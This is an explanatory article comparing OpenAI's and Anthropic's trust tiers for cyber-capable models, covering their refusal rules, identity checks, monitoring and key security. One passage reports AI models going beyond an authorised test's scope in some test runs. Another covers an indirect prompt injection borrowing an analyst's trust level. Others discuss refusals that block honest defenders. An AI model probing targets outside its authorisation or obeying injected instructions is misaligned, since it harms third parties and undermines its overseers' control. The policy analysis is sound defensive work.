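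| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

The exception in the second row is for a Blue user whose organisation has Red approval. That user can get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. The organisation's trust level therefore counts as well as the user's own.

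This exception seems to be recent. An earlier version of the table listed standard safeguards for Astra under Blue, with no exception. In late November, OpenAI still said on its troubleshooting page that reduced refusals on Astra required Red, and that it was working to bring them to Blue. The help page was updated more recently, so it probably gives the current rule.

Approval has no effect until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects. The user then has to turn Daybreak on for a request, and the switch in OpenAI's Codex app is off by default. Ordinary work therefore stays under standard safeguards, even for people with Red access. This protects against accidental use more than against account theft, because someone who takes over an approved account can turn the switch on.

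OpenAI also forbids customers from using Daybreak in products that serve the public. If a security company put a Red model behind a chatbot on its website, every visitor would get the company's trust level without being checked. This would be a kind of provenance laundering, because the visitors' requests would appear to OpenAI to come from the approved company.

### When a stronger model needs a stricter tier

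Weighing the harm of helping attackers against the harm of refusing honest users gives one reason to vary the check by model as well as by user. In an invented example, attackers make up 2% of unverified users who ask for an exploit, 0.5% of Blue users and 0.05% of Red users, and the wording of a request doesn't help tell them from honest users. With an older model, helping one attacker does as much harm as refusing 100 honest users. The provider should then help if the chance that a user is an attacker is below 1/101, or about 1%, so both Blue and Red users qualify. If helping an attacker with a newer model does ten times as much harm, the limit falls to about 0.1% and only Red users qualify.

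That example assumes that defenders lose the same amount when either model refuses them. But a stronger model is more useful to defenders, so they lose more when it refuses them. If the harm an attacker could do and the good a defender could do both grew tenfold, the limit would stay at about 1%, just as a bigger audience didn't change the threshold for removing a celebrity's post. A stricter tier makes sense only if greater capability increases the harm by a larger factor than the good.

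OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the two. Its figures for GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, suggest both are large. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, all of which Mozilla rated high severity. It also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* adds that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level, and that the results have had little independent verification.

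The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. If an open model can already write an exploit, refusing to write it protects hardly anyone. This argument is much weaker for the newest abilities, where attackers have no equivalent to download.

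### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of access for verified security work with three levels, which its *Cyber Verification Program* describes.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
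| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Testing critical systems such as power grids, and the most dangerous techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

All three tiers cover the same models, including recent versions of Mythos, but higher tiers permit more dangerous kinds of work. OpenAI's tiers differ in both the kinds of work they permit and the models they cover. A rule about models is easier to enforce, because the provider always knows which model is answering. To enforce a rule about work, Anthropic's safeguards have to detect from the requests whether a user is analysing malware or building an exploit, and these can look alike. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block permitted work while it tries to reduce false positives.

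It also prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. A trust-tiered system needs a similar minimum check. Requests that state malicious intent are prohibited too, but this rule is the easiest to get round because an attacker can leave the intent out.

Anthropic asks for more evidence at higher tiers. An individual applying for Defense access must show a government ID and describe their security work, and may also have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must provide proof of the company's security programme and evidence of the team's skills. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier with the US government.

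Anthropic is more flexible than OpenAI about services for outsiders. With separate approval, a security firm can let its staff use Claude for a client if the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. A firm with Defense access can also build the model into a product if customers can't direct it or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. This distinction is sensible because a client who only receives a report has much less influence over the model than one who can type instructions to it.

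None of these tiers changes the safeguards on biology. A penetration tester's certificates are no evidence that he can handle dangerous biological research responsibly, so there is little reason for approval in security to count in biology. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it announced a separate special access programme for life-science researchers. It chose customers partly by their biosafety controls and oversight.

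### Error rates by tier

Neither company seems to have published a false positive rate or a misuse rate for each tier. OpenAI's completion rates come closest, but they measure how permissive a model is, not how often it is wrong. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 98% of the advanced requests under Blue. Whether those refusals were mistakes depends on whether the requests came from authorised testers or criminals, and these were test questions with no real user behind them.

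The results for GPT-6 Cyber have the same limitation. It completed 95% of the tasks on the RemoteExploitBench test, while GPT-6 Astra with Blue refused them all. ETV Bharat says that GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, because it couldn't get the exploit to work. One failure at a 95% completion rate implies about 20 tasks. By the rule of three, a model that refuses none of 20 requests could still refuse up to about 15% of similar ones.

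Other evidence suggests that the standard safeguards block a lot of honest work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have had high refusal rates with the leading models. But people who run into refusals are more likely to complain than people who don't, so this doesn't show how often honest work is blocked either.

A provider could measure false positives by randomly sampling refused requests from approved accounts and asking the users to show that the work was authorised. Misuse is harder to measure, because a tier with few detected attacks may have a weaker check. The provider could at least publish how many accounts it has removed from each tier and why.

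### Identity and intent

The most basic objection is that an identity document shows who someone is, not what they plan to do. A criminal may have a valid passport and a job at a security firm. An honest employee can also turn to crime after approval or be deceived by a criminal, just as trusted travellers can be recruited or duped.

Verifying identity still discourages misuse, because a user who has given a legal name has more to lose. It also makes it harder for someone whose account has been closed to open a new one. These effects are strongest for people who value their careers and live where the police might act. They are much weaker for an agent of a hostile government with a well-prepared false identity.

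Continued monitoring is the main safeguard once someone passes the check. Anthropic normally requires everyone in its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. OpenAI says approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no record of requests. But monitoring also has the dual-use problem, because the record of an authorised test can look just like the record of an attack.

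Knowing the scope of a test makes monitoring easier. If a tester has permission to attack one company's servers and the model starts probing another's, something is wrong whatever the tester intended. International Business Times reports that OpenAI has added checks on whether GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. These checks depend on an accurate record of what the user may attack, and a dishonest applicant could supply a false one. Confirming permission with the target's owner would provide stronger evidence but slow down every test.

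Verifying a user doesn't prevent the model from going outside the approved scope. Without special instructions to stay within bounds, GPT-5.6 Cyber did so in 5.51% of OpenAI's test runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and real assignments may be harder. At GPT-5.6 Cyber's rate, an honest team running 1,000 similar tests could have expected about 55 incidents, probably more than a dishonest colleague would cause. OpenAI advises customers to run such work in an isolated environment and to have risky actions reviewed before they take effect.

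A malware analyst approved for fewer refusals may give the model a criminal's file that contains an indirect prompt injection. The analyst's trust level should cover only the analyst's own request. If the model applied it to everything in the conversation, the criminal would get the more permissive behaviour without applying for approval.

### Stolen and shared accounts

Someone who takes over a verified account gets its approval, just as someone who hijacks a mailbox gets its reputation. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to have a physical security key, a small device that holds a login secret nobody can copy. The August announcement set 1 September as the start date for this requirement, but OpenAI's troubleshooting page gave existing members until 1 October. Anyone who removes the key from their account can lose their approval and has to verify their identity again.

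A security key stops a thief who has only a password. It does much less against malware on a computer where the user has already logged in, or against a member who lends a colleague the computer. Programs also often connect with an API key, a piece of text that works for anyone who copies it. Several rules limit what a thief can do with one:

- OpenAI enables Daybreak only for named projects that the organisation's owner selects, so keys from its other projects don't give reduced refusals.
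- Requests to GPT-6 Cyber must come from internet addresses on an allowlist, so a stolen key doesn't work from the thief's own network.
- Anthropic requires organisations in the Defense tier to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 that tier no longer allows long-lived keys at all.

If a key lasts seven days and a thief copies it at a random moment, it works for another three and a half days on average. That is long enough to write an exploit, so short-lived keys are most useful alongside the address allowlist. Neither measure stops an attacker who is already inside the company's network.

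Anthropic's seat limits also discourage sharing. If an organisation exceeds the limit for the Red Team or Specialized tier, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. But two people sharing a login would still take up only one seat.

Verification mistakes can have a similar effect to theft. OpenAI says it corrected a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It doesn't say how many accounts were affected or whether anyone had misused them. Monitoring is worth keeping for verified users partly because the provider's record of who is trustworthy may be wrong.

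### Independent researchers

Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red or for Anthropic's Red Team tier, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. Many people who find serious flaws work alone, including bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay for each flaw they report. They can apply for Blue or Defense. Blue gives them fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI also limits who can join Blue. The programme requires a paid plan and a minimum age of 18, and it isn't available in every region. Support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain it. This fits poorly with OpenAI's statement in April that it wanted "clear, objective criteria" for access, because applicants who don't know which criterion they failed can't correct a mistake.

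Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. While it reviews an application for a higher tier, it gives the applicant any lower tier they qualify for. It also lists the evidence it accepts, which helps small firms. A firm without well-known accreditations can qualify for the Red Team tier if it has been registered for at least a year, publicly describes its testing services, employs two certified testers and can show recent work.

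Restricting the higher tiers to organisations is partly justified, because an organisation can manage its employees' devices, check their backgrounds and control which networks they use. Anthropic requires all three for Red Team access. A single researcher can rarely show that anyone else is supervising the work.

But the rule also excludes individuals whose record is as good as a firm's. A testing firm can show that it belongs in the Red Team tier by pointing to a recent entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities, that credits the firm by name with reporting a flaw. An individual with the same credit can't apply. The provider could offer such people a higher tier in an isolated environment that it runs itself, with a fixed list of targets. It would then rely less on how well it knows them.
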